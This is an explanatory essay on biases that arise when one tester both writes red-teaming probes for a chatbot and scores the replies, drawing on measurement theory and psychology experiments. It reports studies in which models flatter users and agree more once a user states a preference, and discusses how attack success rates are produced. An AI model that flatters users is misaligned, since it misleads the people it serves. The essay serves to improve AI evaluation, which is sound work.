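# Biases when the person who probes a model also scores it

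## The two jobs and the ways they can interfere

Testing an AI model through conversation involves two jobs. A prober writes the questions or attacks and conducts the exchange. A scorer decides how good or harmful the responses were. Either can be a person or a model, and in many tests one person or model does both jobs in a combined role. The model or person being tested is the target.

Having one person do both jobs matters most in red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a scorer judges to have made the model fail. Developers and researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a fix worked. If the person who expected the failures also counted them, the rate may reflect the tester's habits as well as the model's behaviour. People combined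 the two jobs long before chatbots. Oral examiners mark answers to their own questions, and standardized patients (people trained to portray the same medical case consistently to each examinee) may fill in the score sheet afterwards. More recently, AI models have begun to write the probes and score the replies.

### From an expectation to a failure rate

Suppose a tester, Joan, expects a chatbot to flatter its users. She predicts that four out of five replies will flatter, and writes five prompts that each present a piece of work and ask for an opinion. The third reads, "I've decided to open a bakery and I'm really proud of this plan. Is it good?" The chatbot replies that the plan is clear and well organised, that the user's enthusiasm comes through, and that the rent might deserve another look. Joan scores flattery from 0 to 4 and counts a 3 or a 4 as a failure. She gives this reply a 3.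 She reports a failure rate of 80%, which matches her prediction.

Joan had a direct hand in every step of that chain (expectation, probe, response, score, reported rate) except the response, which she influenced by writing the prompt. Real exercises can come close to this. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Each crowdworker first typed a short description of the intended attack, then held a conversation, choosing the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and finally rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, but they did not tell the crowdworkers which model they were talking to. Three reviewers later re-rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts.

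The US standards institute NIST divided the work differently in its ARIA pilot, a trial evaluation of AI applications. According to NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, red teamers try to induce failures and assessors annotate the outputs. But the red teamers also judged their own attacks, reporting in a questionnaire how many they had tried and how many had succeeded. NIST's report on the pilot (2025) shows the two groups' scores side by side. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found arrangements ranging from a single prompting role to separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting.

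### Anchoring, self-confirmation and steering

Joan's 3 for the bakery reply could have gone wrong in several ways.

Anchoring occurs when an earlier value, such as the prober's prediction or the previous response's score, pulls a score toward it. Suppose Joan would give the bakery reply a 2 if she scored it on its own. Having just given the second reply a 4, she gives the bakery reply a 3. If she had given the second reply a 0, she would have given the bakery reply a 1. Anchoring can therefore move a score away from what the tester expects as easily as toward it.

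Self-confirmation means reading an ambiguous response as support for what one already expected. Joan treats the compliment in the bakery reply as the main point and the remark about rent as a token criticism. A tester who expected a blunt chatbot could read the compliment as ordinary politeness and score the same reply as a 1. Self-confirmation can happen without an earlier number, but only when the response is ambiguous. If the chatbot had written that the bakery would lose money, Joan would have had little to reinterpret. When a tester has predicted a high score and the reply is ambiguous, anchoring and self-confirmation both push the score up, and nobody can tell from a single score which one was responsible.

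Someone who scores their own probes can exploit ambiguity in the responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated scorers over the same 1,040 model responses. All eight rejected 918, accepted 10 and split over the remaining 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had labelled successful attacks. The scorers had no stake in the probes, so the result doesn't measure self-confirmation. But it suggests that where failures are rare, most of them may be responses that people can read either way.

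Steering means choosing or wording probes so that the expected failure becomes more likely, which changes the response itself. Joan's prompt announces a decision and adds that the user is proud of it, while a plainer prompt would have asked for the plan's weaknesses. She may not have meant any harm. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists label confirmation bias is better understood as a "positive test strategy", in which people examine cases where they expect to find the property they have in mind. Someone testing for flattery would naturally choose prompts that seem likely to produce it.

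Wording of this kind affects chatbots' answers considerably. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) put 20 personal decisions to 106 models and accepted only yes or no as an answer. Some prompts asked a plain question, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. Others first stated the user's preference ("I've settled on Luna"). Stating the preference raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh tested both options of every choice, which cancels out any preference a model had for one of them. The answers were classified by exact match, so the effect is in the responses and not in a judge's reading of them. The 24-point figure should not be applied to Joan's case, because agreeing about a cat's name is a mild form of flattery and one-word answers are very different from a real conversation. *SWAYed by False Premises*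 (2026) cites controlled experiments by Shaikh and colleagues that had similar results, in which models deferred to users more after statements than after questions, and more still when the user spoke in the first person.

A tester can also guess wrong about which wording will steer the model. In Parikh's basic wording, adding "right?" to the end of a claim lowered agreement by about 7 points relative to the plain question, even though it seems to invite a yes. The hesitant "maybe?" produced 27 points more agreement than "right?".

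Whoever writes the instructions can steer the probing before the prober types anything. Feffer and colleagues generated 22,500 attacks, using one attacking model and one judge model throughout while varying the instructions and the target model. Changing the area of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Both figures are rough because the study covered only three areas of harm and five main targets. Still, they are close enough that readers who see different success rates should ask about the instructions before drawing conclusions about the models.

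Another cause of these distortions is divided attention. Joan reads each reply while planning her next message, so she may miss the sentence about rent, or rely on her expectation because that is quicker than rereading. This could plausibly happen in any live exchange, though the red-teaming studies described above did not measure it.

The other cause is a stake in the result, meaning pay, rank or reputation tied to finding failures. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a project to teach models which instructions take priority, had human red teamers attack several systems and split a bounty among those who succeeded. The bounty gave them a reason to steer harder, which the organisers presumably wanted. If the same prober also decided what counted as success, the bounty would reward generous scoring too. Flat pay removes that temptation but creates others. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers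 per set of five conversations, and some used a template to produce attacks quickly and finish more sets.

### What a second reader inherits

Suppose a colleague who doesn't know Joan's prediction or her scores rescores the five transcripts. If Joan's 3 came from anchoring, self-confirmation or a sentence she missed, the colleague can correct it, because these distortions change only the score and the reply is still there to read. But if Joan's prompt pushed the chatbot to flatter, the colleague and any later reader will find real flattery and score it as such, because steering changes the transcript itself.

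Psychologists made much the same distinction for their own experiments. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, separate "noninteractional" biases, which occur in the researcher's mind, eye or hand and do not affect the participant's behaviour, from "interactional" ones, which do. In their clearest example of an interactional bias, a dozen student experimenters trained rats to run a maze. Half the students had been told that their rats came from a bright strain and half that theirs came from a dull one, although the rats had been assigned at random. The supposedly bright rats learned better. Rosnow and Rosenthal conclude that the expectation affected the rats' performance and not the students' evaluation of it, because nothing suggested that the students had falsified their results. That conclusion is a little hasty, because honest recording errors can also favour one result,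 and the same book reports a small set of experiments in which such errors favoured the researcher's hypothesis more often than chance would explain.

A chatbot test has an advantage over the maze because the log preserves the whole exchange, and anyone can check the scoring against it. But the log leaves out whatever Joan discarded. If she tried eight prompts and kept the five that worked best, her colleague sees only those five.

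Some arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected success rate as

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

where a is the true rate of failure on the probes, t is the share of real failures that the scorer catches, and f is the share of acceptable responses that the scorer wrongly counts as failures. Imagine that Joan runs several hundred prompts. With a = 0.40, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, she should report 42%. Now let self-confirmation triple her false alarms, so that f = 0.3: the report rises to 54%. Or let her score as carefully as before but steer, so that the chatbot really does flatter in 55% of replies. The report is again 54%. A careful second reader brings the first figure back down to 42% and leaves the second where it was.

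In a longer conversation, scoring errors can also distort the probing. A prober who misreads the first reply as flattery will press the point in the second message, and so steer the conversation. Divided attention can also affect the probing. If the prober overlooks a reply that called for a follow-up question, a second reader cannot recover the missing answer from the transcript.

The closest thing to a test of this coupling comes from automated attacks that sample many replies to a prompt, keep the highest-scoring one and then ask a judge whether it counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues compared runs where one judge both selected the reply and gave the final score with runs where a separate model did the selecting. Using a separate selector lowered the attacks' success rate only modestly. This offers limited reassurance, because the selector had the same kind of training as the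 judge, on data from the same distribution, and probably shared many of its mistakes.

### Differences that are not bias

If Joan gives the bakery reply a 3 and her colleague gives it a 1, one of them may be biased, or neither may be.

Scorers may disagree without being biased. When three reviewers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues judged whether attacks had succeeded, their agreement was only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though none of them had written the attacks. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two automated scorers flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Disagreement with no consistent direction tends to average out over many responses and scorers. Bias does not, because it pushes scores in one direction, which is why Rosnow and Rosenthal compare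 it to a grocer's thumb on the scale.

Joan may also be a severe marker who would have given a 3 to anyone's transcript. General severity affects the reported success rate. For example, Wan and colleagues took one set of scores from 1 to 5 and got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. But general severity doesn't depend on who wrote the probe. To isolate the effect of the combined role, we need the own-probe difference, which is how much higher or lower Joan rates responses to her own probes than to other people's, after allowing for her general severity and the difficulty of the probes. We can't estimate this from the five transcripts because they all come from Joan's own probes.

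The prober may also know something that a second reader doesn't. Suppose Joan left staff wages out of the bakery plan on purpose. Praise for a well-organised plan now looks much more like flattery. The colleague who gave it a 1 had no way of knowing about the omission, so Joan's score is better. This problem is common in red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge an answer about making methamphetamine, and Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can judge a snippet of code may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A second reader can therefore correct the prober's score only if they know what the prober knew. Joan could note the missing wages next to the prompt for the second reader, without sharing her prediction.

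### Finding failures and counting them

Whether steering is a fault depends on what the test is for. Much red teaming is a search for failures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes ARIA's red-teaming exercise, in which 457 people enrolled and participants tried to produce as many violations as possible from three language models. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", because one genuine failure shows that the failure can happen. If even one of Joan's five replies is plain flattery, she has shown that the chatbot can flatter. A leading prompt is useful for that purpose. The danger is a false find, which somebody else can guard against by checking the transcript and, where possible, running the prompt again.

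The prober has not shown that the model flatters 80% of the time. An estimate needs a defined population of prompts, a stated criterion for failure and a fixed number of attempts. Repeated attempts alone can distort it, since a prompt that succeeds on average once in a hundred tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The choice of prompts can distort it just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as political activities forbidden by OpenAI's policy, a category where it had reported success rates above 80%. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one of the ten prompts, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

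A low count of failures is also an unreliable measure of how often they occur. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its participants were never told to look for. The prompts are another reason not to read counts as frequencies. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, describes datasets whose makers design the prompts to provoke failures. Such prompts are useful for finding failures but are a poor sample of ordinary use.

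To estimate a rate, Joan would have to draw her prompts from what users actually write, fix them before she sees any reply, and report all of them. Removing the pride from the bakery prompt would not be enough. Parikh asked about the same choices in three neutral ways, and the models agreed 31%, 48% or 71% of the time depending on the wording. Even a tester with no expectations would need to sample many wordings before quoting a rate.

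## What measurement theory says about one person doing both jobs

Joan's 80% depends on the chatbot, the prompts she wrote and how she scored the replies. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone. If testers change the attack procedure or the scoring rule, the rate changes while the model stays the same. Examiners have the same problem, because a mark depends on the candidate, the question and the marker. Since the 1970s they have had a theory for working out how much each contributes. Applied to Joan's test, it explains why nobody can find the bias of a combined role in the scores themselves, and how a modest amount of swapping would reveal it.

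### Splitting a score into parts

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 monograph, treats a score as an overall average plus a series of departures from it, each with its own source. Suppose several testers probe several chatbots, and every tester scores every transcript, including other people's. One score is then

X = μ + T + P + S + TP + TS + PS + E

where μ is the overall average. T is how far this target's scores lie above or below the average, P does the same for this prober's probes, and S for this scorer's marking. The paired terms cover combinations. TP is large if this prober's probes happen to hit a weak spot of this target, TS if this scorer is unusually hard on this target, and PS if this scorer marks this prober's transcripts in an unusual way. E is whatever remains. The theory estimates how much the scores vary because of each term,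 and the resulting figures are the variance components.

In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) works through an invented example with this structure, in which people write essays on several prompts and the same raters mark every essay. In the table below, the essay writers correspond to targets, the prompts to probers and the raters to scorers. The last column shows what remains if each prober scores only their own probes.

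| Source of variation | Variance when everyone scores everything | What it becomes in a combined role |
|---|---|---|
| Target (T) | 0.25 | target, 0.25 |
| Prober (P) | 0.06 | part of tester, 0.08 |
| Scorer (S) | 0.02 | part of tester, 0.08 |
| Prober and scorer (PS) | 0.00 | part of tester, 0.08 |
| Target and prober (TP) | 0.15 | part of target and tester, 0.31 |
| Target and scorer (TS) | 0.04 | part of target and tester, 0.31 |
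| Remainder (E) | 0.12 | part of target and tester, 0.31 |

In this example, the prompts matter much more than the raters. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, observes that it is usually easier to get raters to behave alike than to make tasks equally difficult. If red teaming is similar, the choice of prober will affect the results more than the choice of scorer. But the example's figures are made up and concern essays, and only the way they combine applies to chatbots.

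### What merges in a combined role

When each tester scores only their own probes, every score that contains Joan's P also contains her S. The equation shrinks to

X = μ + T + (P + S + PS) + (TP + TS + E)

and the scores can supply only one figure for each bracket. In Brennan's example the first bracket has a variance of 0.08. If the raters had varied by 0.06 and the prompts by 0.02, it would also have been 0.08, and nobody looking at the scores could tell the two cases apart.

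Even the simple sum is optimistic, because it leaves out any correlation between the prober's and the scorer's effects. These may be correlated when one person does both jobs. For example, a tester who is sure that chatbots flatter may write leading prompts and also read the replies as flattery. The variance of the first bracket then includes an extra term, twice the covariance of P and S, which also can't be detected from the scores.

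Matters are worse with only one tester, which Brennan calls "the problem of one". Suppose Joan alone tests a dozen chatbots. The second bracket now merges with T, because no other tester can show which differences between the chatbots are real and which are specific to her prompts and marking. With Brennan's figures, the chatbots would appear to vary by 0.56, of which only 0.25 would be real.

Medical schools run into this regularly in the OSCE, or objective structured clinical examination, where candidates rotate through timed practical stations. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, list examiners, standardized patients and cases as separate sources of error in such an exam. But *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* describes a graduating exam with 72 stations and one examiner at each. The researchers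 could not separate the effects of the station, the patient and the examiner, so they analysed the three as one. Pairing each station with a single examiner was enough to merge the effects, even though the patients did not score anybody.

A different statistical model doesn't help. The main alternative is the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts the odds of one score rather than the score just below it. Adapted to red teaming, where a high score means a bad failure, it reads

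ln(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = target + prober + scorer − step k

Here "target" is how prone the target is to fail, "prober" is how strongly the probes provoke failure, "scorer" is how readily the scorer records a failure, and "step k" is how hard it is to move up to score k. Examiners like the model because it corrects marks for the rater's severity. *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Eckes, 2009) applies it to 18 trained raters of a German writing test. After adjustment for the candidates' ability, the harshest rater's marks were 1.23 points lower than the most lenient rater's, on a scale with only four levels. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same kind of model to AI models that rate summaries.

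When one person does both jobs, their prober and scorer values appear in the model only as a sum. If Joan's prober value rises by 1 and her scorer value falls by 1, every predicted probability stays the same. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, in the manual for a program that fits these models (Facets), gives the example of a student labeled both "John" and "male". The program cannot divide his ability between the two labels.

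An analyst can force an answer by adding an assumption. An analyst who assumes that all testers are equally severe will attribute every difference between them to their probes, while one who assumes that their probes are equally provocative will attribute every difference to their marking. The two assumptions fit the scores equally well. Discussing a similar fix, Linacre (2013) acknowledges in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* that such constraints are always partly arbitrary.

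### Why more testers do not remove the bias

Testers' random quirks cancel out if enough testers take part. If n self-scoring testers each score the same chatbot once, the variance of their average is (0.08 + 0.31)/n with Brennan's figures. The typical error falls from about 0.31 with four testers to 0.06 with a hundred.

But if every tester scores responses to their own probes 0.3 points too high, the reported average will be 0.3 points too high whether there are four testers or a hundred. The theory assumes that PS averages to zero over all possible pairs of probers and scorers. A combined role uses only the pairs in which both are the same person, and those need not average to zero. With five or more testers, the shared bias contributes more to the expected squared error than chance does. With a hundred, the bias is about five times the random error, so the study would report a narrow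 confidence interval around the wrong value.

Repeating the study has the same weakness. Brennan describes testing organisations that defend their essay scoring by averaging the agreement between raters over many studies, each using a single prompt. Every study mixes the writer's general ability with how well that prompt suited them, so the average does too.

Ordinary reliability checks can also miss a bias that all the scorers share. Kishore (2026) demonstrated this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* with simulated scores from three language models, into which he had built a preference for longer answers. Repeated runs of the same model and instructions agreed almost perfectly, and the models' combined scores correlated 0.88 with the human average. The preference showed up only when he compared the gap between the models' and the humans' scores with answer length. It even made the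 scores look more reliable, because under the theory any stable difference between answers counts as real. Having the same scorer mark everything twice is an even weaker check. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot in which an AI judge gave each of 20 responses the same score both times and so earned a perfect reliability coefficient, as a consistently bad judge would have done.

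Comparisons between chatbots are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. If the same testers probe two chatbots and inflate their own scores by 0.3 for both, the difference between the two is unaffected. Measurement theory therefore distinguishes relative error, which matters for rankings, from absolute error, which matters for a figure such as "fails 80% of the time". However, the bias cancels only if it is equal for both chatbots. Testers who know which chatbot is the new, supposedly safer version may interpret its ambiguous replies more favorably. Concealing which chatbot is being tested therefore helps even when the testers score their own work.

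### Measuring the own-probe difference with a swap

Brennan's way out of confounding is to run an extra study, which can be small, in which the merged effects vary separately. For Joan this means finding a second tester, Omar, and having each of them score both sets of transcripts. Let Yij be the mean score for prober i and scorer j, with Joan as 1 and Omar as 2. If d is the amount that scorers add to their own probes' responses, then, apart from random error,

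Y11 = μ + P1 + S1 + d

Y22 = μ + P2 + S2 + d

Y12 = μ + P1 + S2

Y21 = μ + P2 + S1

The first two lines add up to 2μ + P1 + P2 + S1 + S2 + 2d. The last two add up to the same thing without the 2d. Subtracting one total from the other and halving the result gives the own-probe difference:

D = [(Y11 + Y22) − (Y12 + Y21)] / 2

Suppose the flattery scores, from 0 to 4, come out like this:

| | Joan scores | Omar scores |
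|---|---|---|
| Joan's probes | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Omar's probes | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Then D = [(2.9 + 1.8) − (2.2 + 2.1)] / 2 = 0.2. Having Omar rescore only Joan's transcripts would have suggested a difference of 0.7, because Joan gave them 2.9 and he gave them 2.2. But Joan also scores Omar's transcripts higher than he does. Of the 0.7 gap, 0.5 is her general tendency to give higher scores than Omar, and 0.2 is the own-probe difference.

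Both scorers must mark the same recorded responses, and neither should see the other's scores first, because anchoring will pull the scores together. If each tester contributes N independent transcripts, and the gap between the two scorers' marks on a single transcript has a standard deviation of s, the standard error of D is s/√(2N). With s = 1, fifty transcripts from each tester give a standard error of 0.1, which makes a D of 0.2 just about detectable. Five from each give a standard error of 0.32, which is too large to detect a D of 0.2.

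The bigger assumption is that severity and difficulty add up, and that the pairing of prober and scorer makes a further difference only when they are the same person. Suppose Joan probes for flattery and is strict about it, while Omar probes for medical errors and is strict about those. Each will score their own transcripts higher, and D will be positive, even if Joan would have been just as strict with flattery prompts written by somebody else. Assigning both testers the same topics reduces this problem. Private knowledge, like the wages Joan left out of the bakery plan, can also make D positive when the prober's score is the better one.

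D is also an average over the two testers, so it is zero if Joan adds 0.4 to the scores of her own transcripts and Omar subtracts 0.4 from his. D is also zero if both testers expect flattery and overrate it equally in everybody's transcripts. D doesn't detect steering either, because the formula treats the effect of leading prompts as part of P, which cancels.

With three or more testers, if everyone scores everyone, the equivalent of D is the average of the self-scored cells minus the average of the others. A third tester also makes it possible to roughly estimate how much pairings vary for other reasons. The same calculation works for two AI models that score each other's probes.

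Full swapping takes a lot of scoring, and examiners have designs that need less. In Eckes's data, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles, which was enough to put all 18 on a common scale. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that if most work gets only one rating, all the raters should also mark the same small linking set. When testers score responses to their own probes, the linking set has to include some of those responses. If it consists of an outsider's transcripts, it shows how severe Joan is in general, but nobody else has scored responses to her probes, so any difference in how severely she scores them can't be separated from the difficulty of the probes.

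#### Near the ends of the scale

The formula becomes unreliable when scores approach the top of the scale. Suppose the true own-probe difference is 0.4, and that without an upper limit the cells would be 4.4 for Joan scoring her own probes, 3.6 for Omar scoring hers, and 3.0 for each of them scoring his. Joan can't give more than 4, so the 4.4 becomes 4.0 and D is 0.2, half its true size. The limit can also create a difference where none exists. If the cells would have been 4.4, 3.6, 3.4 and 2.6 (the 3.4 being Joan's score for Omar's probes), the true difference would be zero, but the limit would make D −0.2, as though testers scored their own probes more harshly. In real data, the limit starts to distort averages well below 4, because it applies to each individual score.

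Percentages have a similar problem near zero, which matters more for red teaming because most attacks on a good model fail. Suppose Joan's probes multiply the odds of a recorded failure by four and her readiness to record failures multiplies them by three, again with no own-probe difference. If Omar records failures in 2% of his own transcripts, he records them in 8% of Joan's, while Joan records them in 6% of his and 20% of her own. D is then a spurious 4 percentage points. Using log odds in the formula instead of percentages brings D back to zero, but this fails if a cell contains no failures or only failures, because the log odds are then infinite. For short scales, Kishore advises reporting how the scores are distributed and checking the result with a model made for ordered categories.

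### False alarms when real failures are rare

A scorer who treats their own probes the same as anyone else's still makes mistakes, and when real failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the recorded failures. If 50 of 1,000 replies are real failures, a scorer who misses 10% of them catches 45. If the scorer also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 acceptable replies, that adds an average of 47.5 false alarms. About 51% of the recorded failures are then false, and the reported failure rate is 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate of 5%.

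Error rates like these are realistic for an AI judge on an easy task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether paired items from different peer reviews were similar. It missed 13% of the similar pairs and wrongly judged 3% of the others similar. If 5% of cases were real failures, those rates would make 41% of recorded failures false. The 3% rests on only three mistakes in 94 pairs, though, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Other judges miss far more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked agents handling transactions and noticed only about a fifth of the known error patterns. If such a judge reports a failure rate near zero, that is almost no evidence about the real rate.

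If a second scorer must agree before anything counts as a failure, and the two make their mistakes independently, both catch 81% of the 50 real failures, or 40.5, and both wrongly flag 0.25% of the acceptable replies, or about 2.4. Only about 5.5% of the recorded failures are then false, but the share of real failures missed rises from 10% to 19%.

A second scorer is especially useful when the first is a prober with a stake in the result. Suppose self-confirmation triples Joan's false-alarm rate to 15%. If she scored alone, 76% of her recorded failures would be false. If a failure counts only when Omar, whose false-alarm rate is 5%, independently agrees, that share falls to 15%.

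Much of this gain disappears if the scorers share their mistakes. If the second scorer repeated half of the first one's 47.5 false alarms, and the catches stayed at 40.5, 37% of the recorded failures would still be false. Two people may share an expectation about the chatbot, and two AI judges trained on overlapping data may share blind spots. High agreement between scorers can therefore result from shared mistakes as well as from accurate scoring.

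One can also leave the individual mistakes alone and correct the overall rate. Rearranging the formula from the previous section gives

a = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

where a is again the true failure rate, t the scorer's catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology. It turns the reported 9.25% back into 5%, provided that f really is 5%. If the analyst wrongly believes f to be 3%, the answer is 7%, and with 7% it is just under 3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites epidemiological work in which the corrected figure had a larger average squared error than the uncorrected one. In a combined role the analyst also has to measure f on the prober's own transcripts, because a figure from other people's would leave out the very bias in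 question.

### Stopping at the first recorded success

A prober who scores each reply as it arrives can stop as soon as one counts as a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives ten harmless replies in a row and the tester wrongly flags 5% of such replies. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

So if a hundred testers each tried up to ten times and stopped at their first success, about forty would report having broken a chatbot that never failed. With up to twenty tries, the chance of a false report rises from about 40% to 64%. With up to ten tries and a false-alarm rate of 15%, as in Joan's bad case, it is 80%. This may account for some of the successes that red teamers claim and later readers do not confirm.

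Stopping early also distorts the success rate per attempt. If each tester divides their successes by their attempts, one who stops after a false alarm on the first attempt reports 100%, and one who stops after a false alarm on the second reports 50%. The hundred testers' rates average about 13%, although each reply had only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Dividing the testers' total successes by their total attempts gives 5% again, but only if they recorded their failed attempts.

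Kaur's analysis quantifies the lost evidence. If a procedure has a false-positive probability of ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε. With one attempt and a 5% chance of a false positive, the odds are multiplied by 20. If the prober actually tries up to ten times and stops at the first success, ε is 0.40 and the odds are multiplied by only 2.5. A second scorer with independent errors who checks the recorded success would let a false one through in about 2% of such runs. This would raise the factor to about 50, or slightly less because the second scorer would also reject some real successes.

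## Experiments on people who question others and judge the answers

The swap between Joan and Omar shows how testers treat responses to their own probes, but it can't detect steering. Psychologists can detect it by randomly giving questioners different expectations, recording the interviews, and playing the recordings to outsiders who don't know what each questioner expected. If the outsiders hear a bigger difference than chance would produce, the expectations must have changed the answers.

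### Looking for extroverts

In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked 58 women at the University of Minnesota to prepare to interview a stranger. Each woman received a description of a typical extrovert or a typical introvert and had to find out how well it fitted the stranger. The women each chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Nine students had already classified 11 of the questions as ones people would normally ask an extrovert, such as what the person would do to liven up a party. They classified another 10 as questions for an introvert, such as what the person disliked about loud parties, and 5 as neutral.

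Women checking whether a stranger was an extrovert chose more of the extrovert questions, and women checking for an introvert chose more of the introvert questions. Both differences were about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Some of the women heard that the description came from a personality test the stranger had taken, while others had no reason to think it was true, but this made little difference to the questions they chose. So a tester may steer a chatbot toward a problem she doesn't believe it has, just because someone asked her to check for it.

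Snyder and Swann then tried to stop people from favouring questions that matched their hypothesis. They told 30 women that the stranger belonged to a sorority in which either 23 or 7 of the 30 members were extroverts, and asked them to find out whether she was an extrovert. Both groups favoured extrovert questions to the same degree. This was a rather weak test, because the women who heard the lower number still rated the likelihood of meeting an extrovert at 3.8 on a six-point scale, against 5.0 for the others. Another 30 women heard that whoever devised the most informative set of questions would win $25. They still favoured questions that matched their hypothesis, by about one standard deviation, with no reliable difference from women who had not been offered money. Only two of the 30 chose equal numbers of extrovert and introvert questions, and one of those two won the $25 on a coin toss.

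In the remaining experiment, forty people each interviewed a different stranger. Twenty tested the hypothesis that the stranger was an extrovert, and twenty tested the hypothesis that the stranger was an introvert. Twelve judges who knew nothing about the hypotheses then listened to six answers from each interview, hearing only the voice of the person answering. They rated the strangers in the extrovert group as more extroverted, confident, poised and energetic than those in the introvert group. On a scale combining ten traits, the gap was about 0.7 standard deviations. With only forty interviews, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.3 standard deviations.

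The judges had no expectation to confirm, so the difference must have been in the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that questioners steer the answers they get. But Snyder and Swann didn't ask the interviewers for their own verdicts, so the experiment can't show how much further those verdicts would have shifted toward the expectation.

### When it makes sense to look for what one expects

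The list of questions may have exaggerated the women's bias, because it had only 5 neutral questions and everyone had to choose at least 7 that presupposed one trait or the other. In the early 1980s, several researchers, including Trope and Bassok, studied whether people prefer diagnostic questions, which extroverts and introverts would answer differently. Klayman and Ha conclude from these studies that people choose reasonably diagnostic questions when they have the opportunity, but still prefer questions to which a "yes" would support their hypothesis. Someone who suspects that a stranger is introverted will ask "Are you shy?", which is a fair question because an extrovert can say no.

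The likelihood ratio, the usual measure of how diagnostic an answer is, divides the probability of the answer if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose 70% of introverts and 20% of extroverts would say they are shy. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the stranger is an introvert by 3.5. Now suppose 90% of extroverts and 80% of introverts can think of a way to liven up a party. A good suggestion multiplies the odds that the stranger is an extrovert by only about 1.1, so it is very weak evidence.

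Joan's bakery prompt may be more like the party question. If even a fairly candid chatbot would compliment a proud baker 80% of the time, a compliment is only weak evidence that this chatbot is a flatterer. A reader who knew the 80% figure could allow for it, but one who treated the compliment as an answer to a neutral question would draw too strong a conclusion.

Looking for expected cases can also be the quickest way to find out that one is wrong. Klayman and Ha show this with some probability theory. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and suppose the tester's hypothesis picks out a share of the same size. Let z⁺ be the chance that a case the hypothesis picks out turns out not to have the property, and z⁻ the chance that a case it leaves out does have it. Then

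z⁻ = z⁺ × p / (1 − p)

If the property is rare, z⁻ is much smaller than z⁺, so the tester is more likely to find an error among the cases she expected to have the property. Suppose Joan believes that a chatbot flatters users who sound proud and no others. Proud users send 10% of messages, and 10% of all replies are flattering, but only half of the replies to proud users are. Each proud prompt then has a 50% chance of proving her wrong. The other half of the flattering replies go to the remaining 90% of messages, so each of those prompts has only a 5.6% chance of proving her wrong.

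This defence fails if Joan's hypothesis is too narrow. Klayman and Ha's example is an experiment in which Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed that the numbers had to increase by two and proposed triples such as 6, 8, 10, which all fitted because the actual rule was any increasing numbers. If the chatbot flatters everyone, Joan will likewise be right about every proud user she tries and will never notice that pride is irrelevant.

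People did much better on a later version of Wason's task, in which the experimenters labelled each triple DAX or MED instead of saying whether it fit the rule. People then treated the labels as two rules and looked for examples of both. A test organiser could try something similar by asking testers for one description of the prompts that bring out flattery and another of the prompts that bring out blunt criticism. Testers could still look for the cases they expect, because each description would give them a reason to look in a different place.

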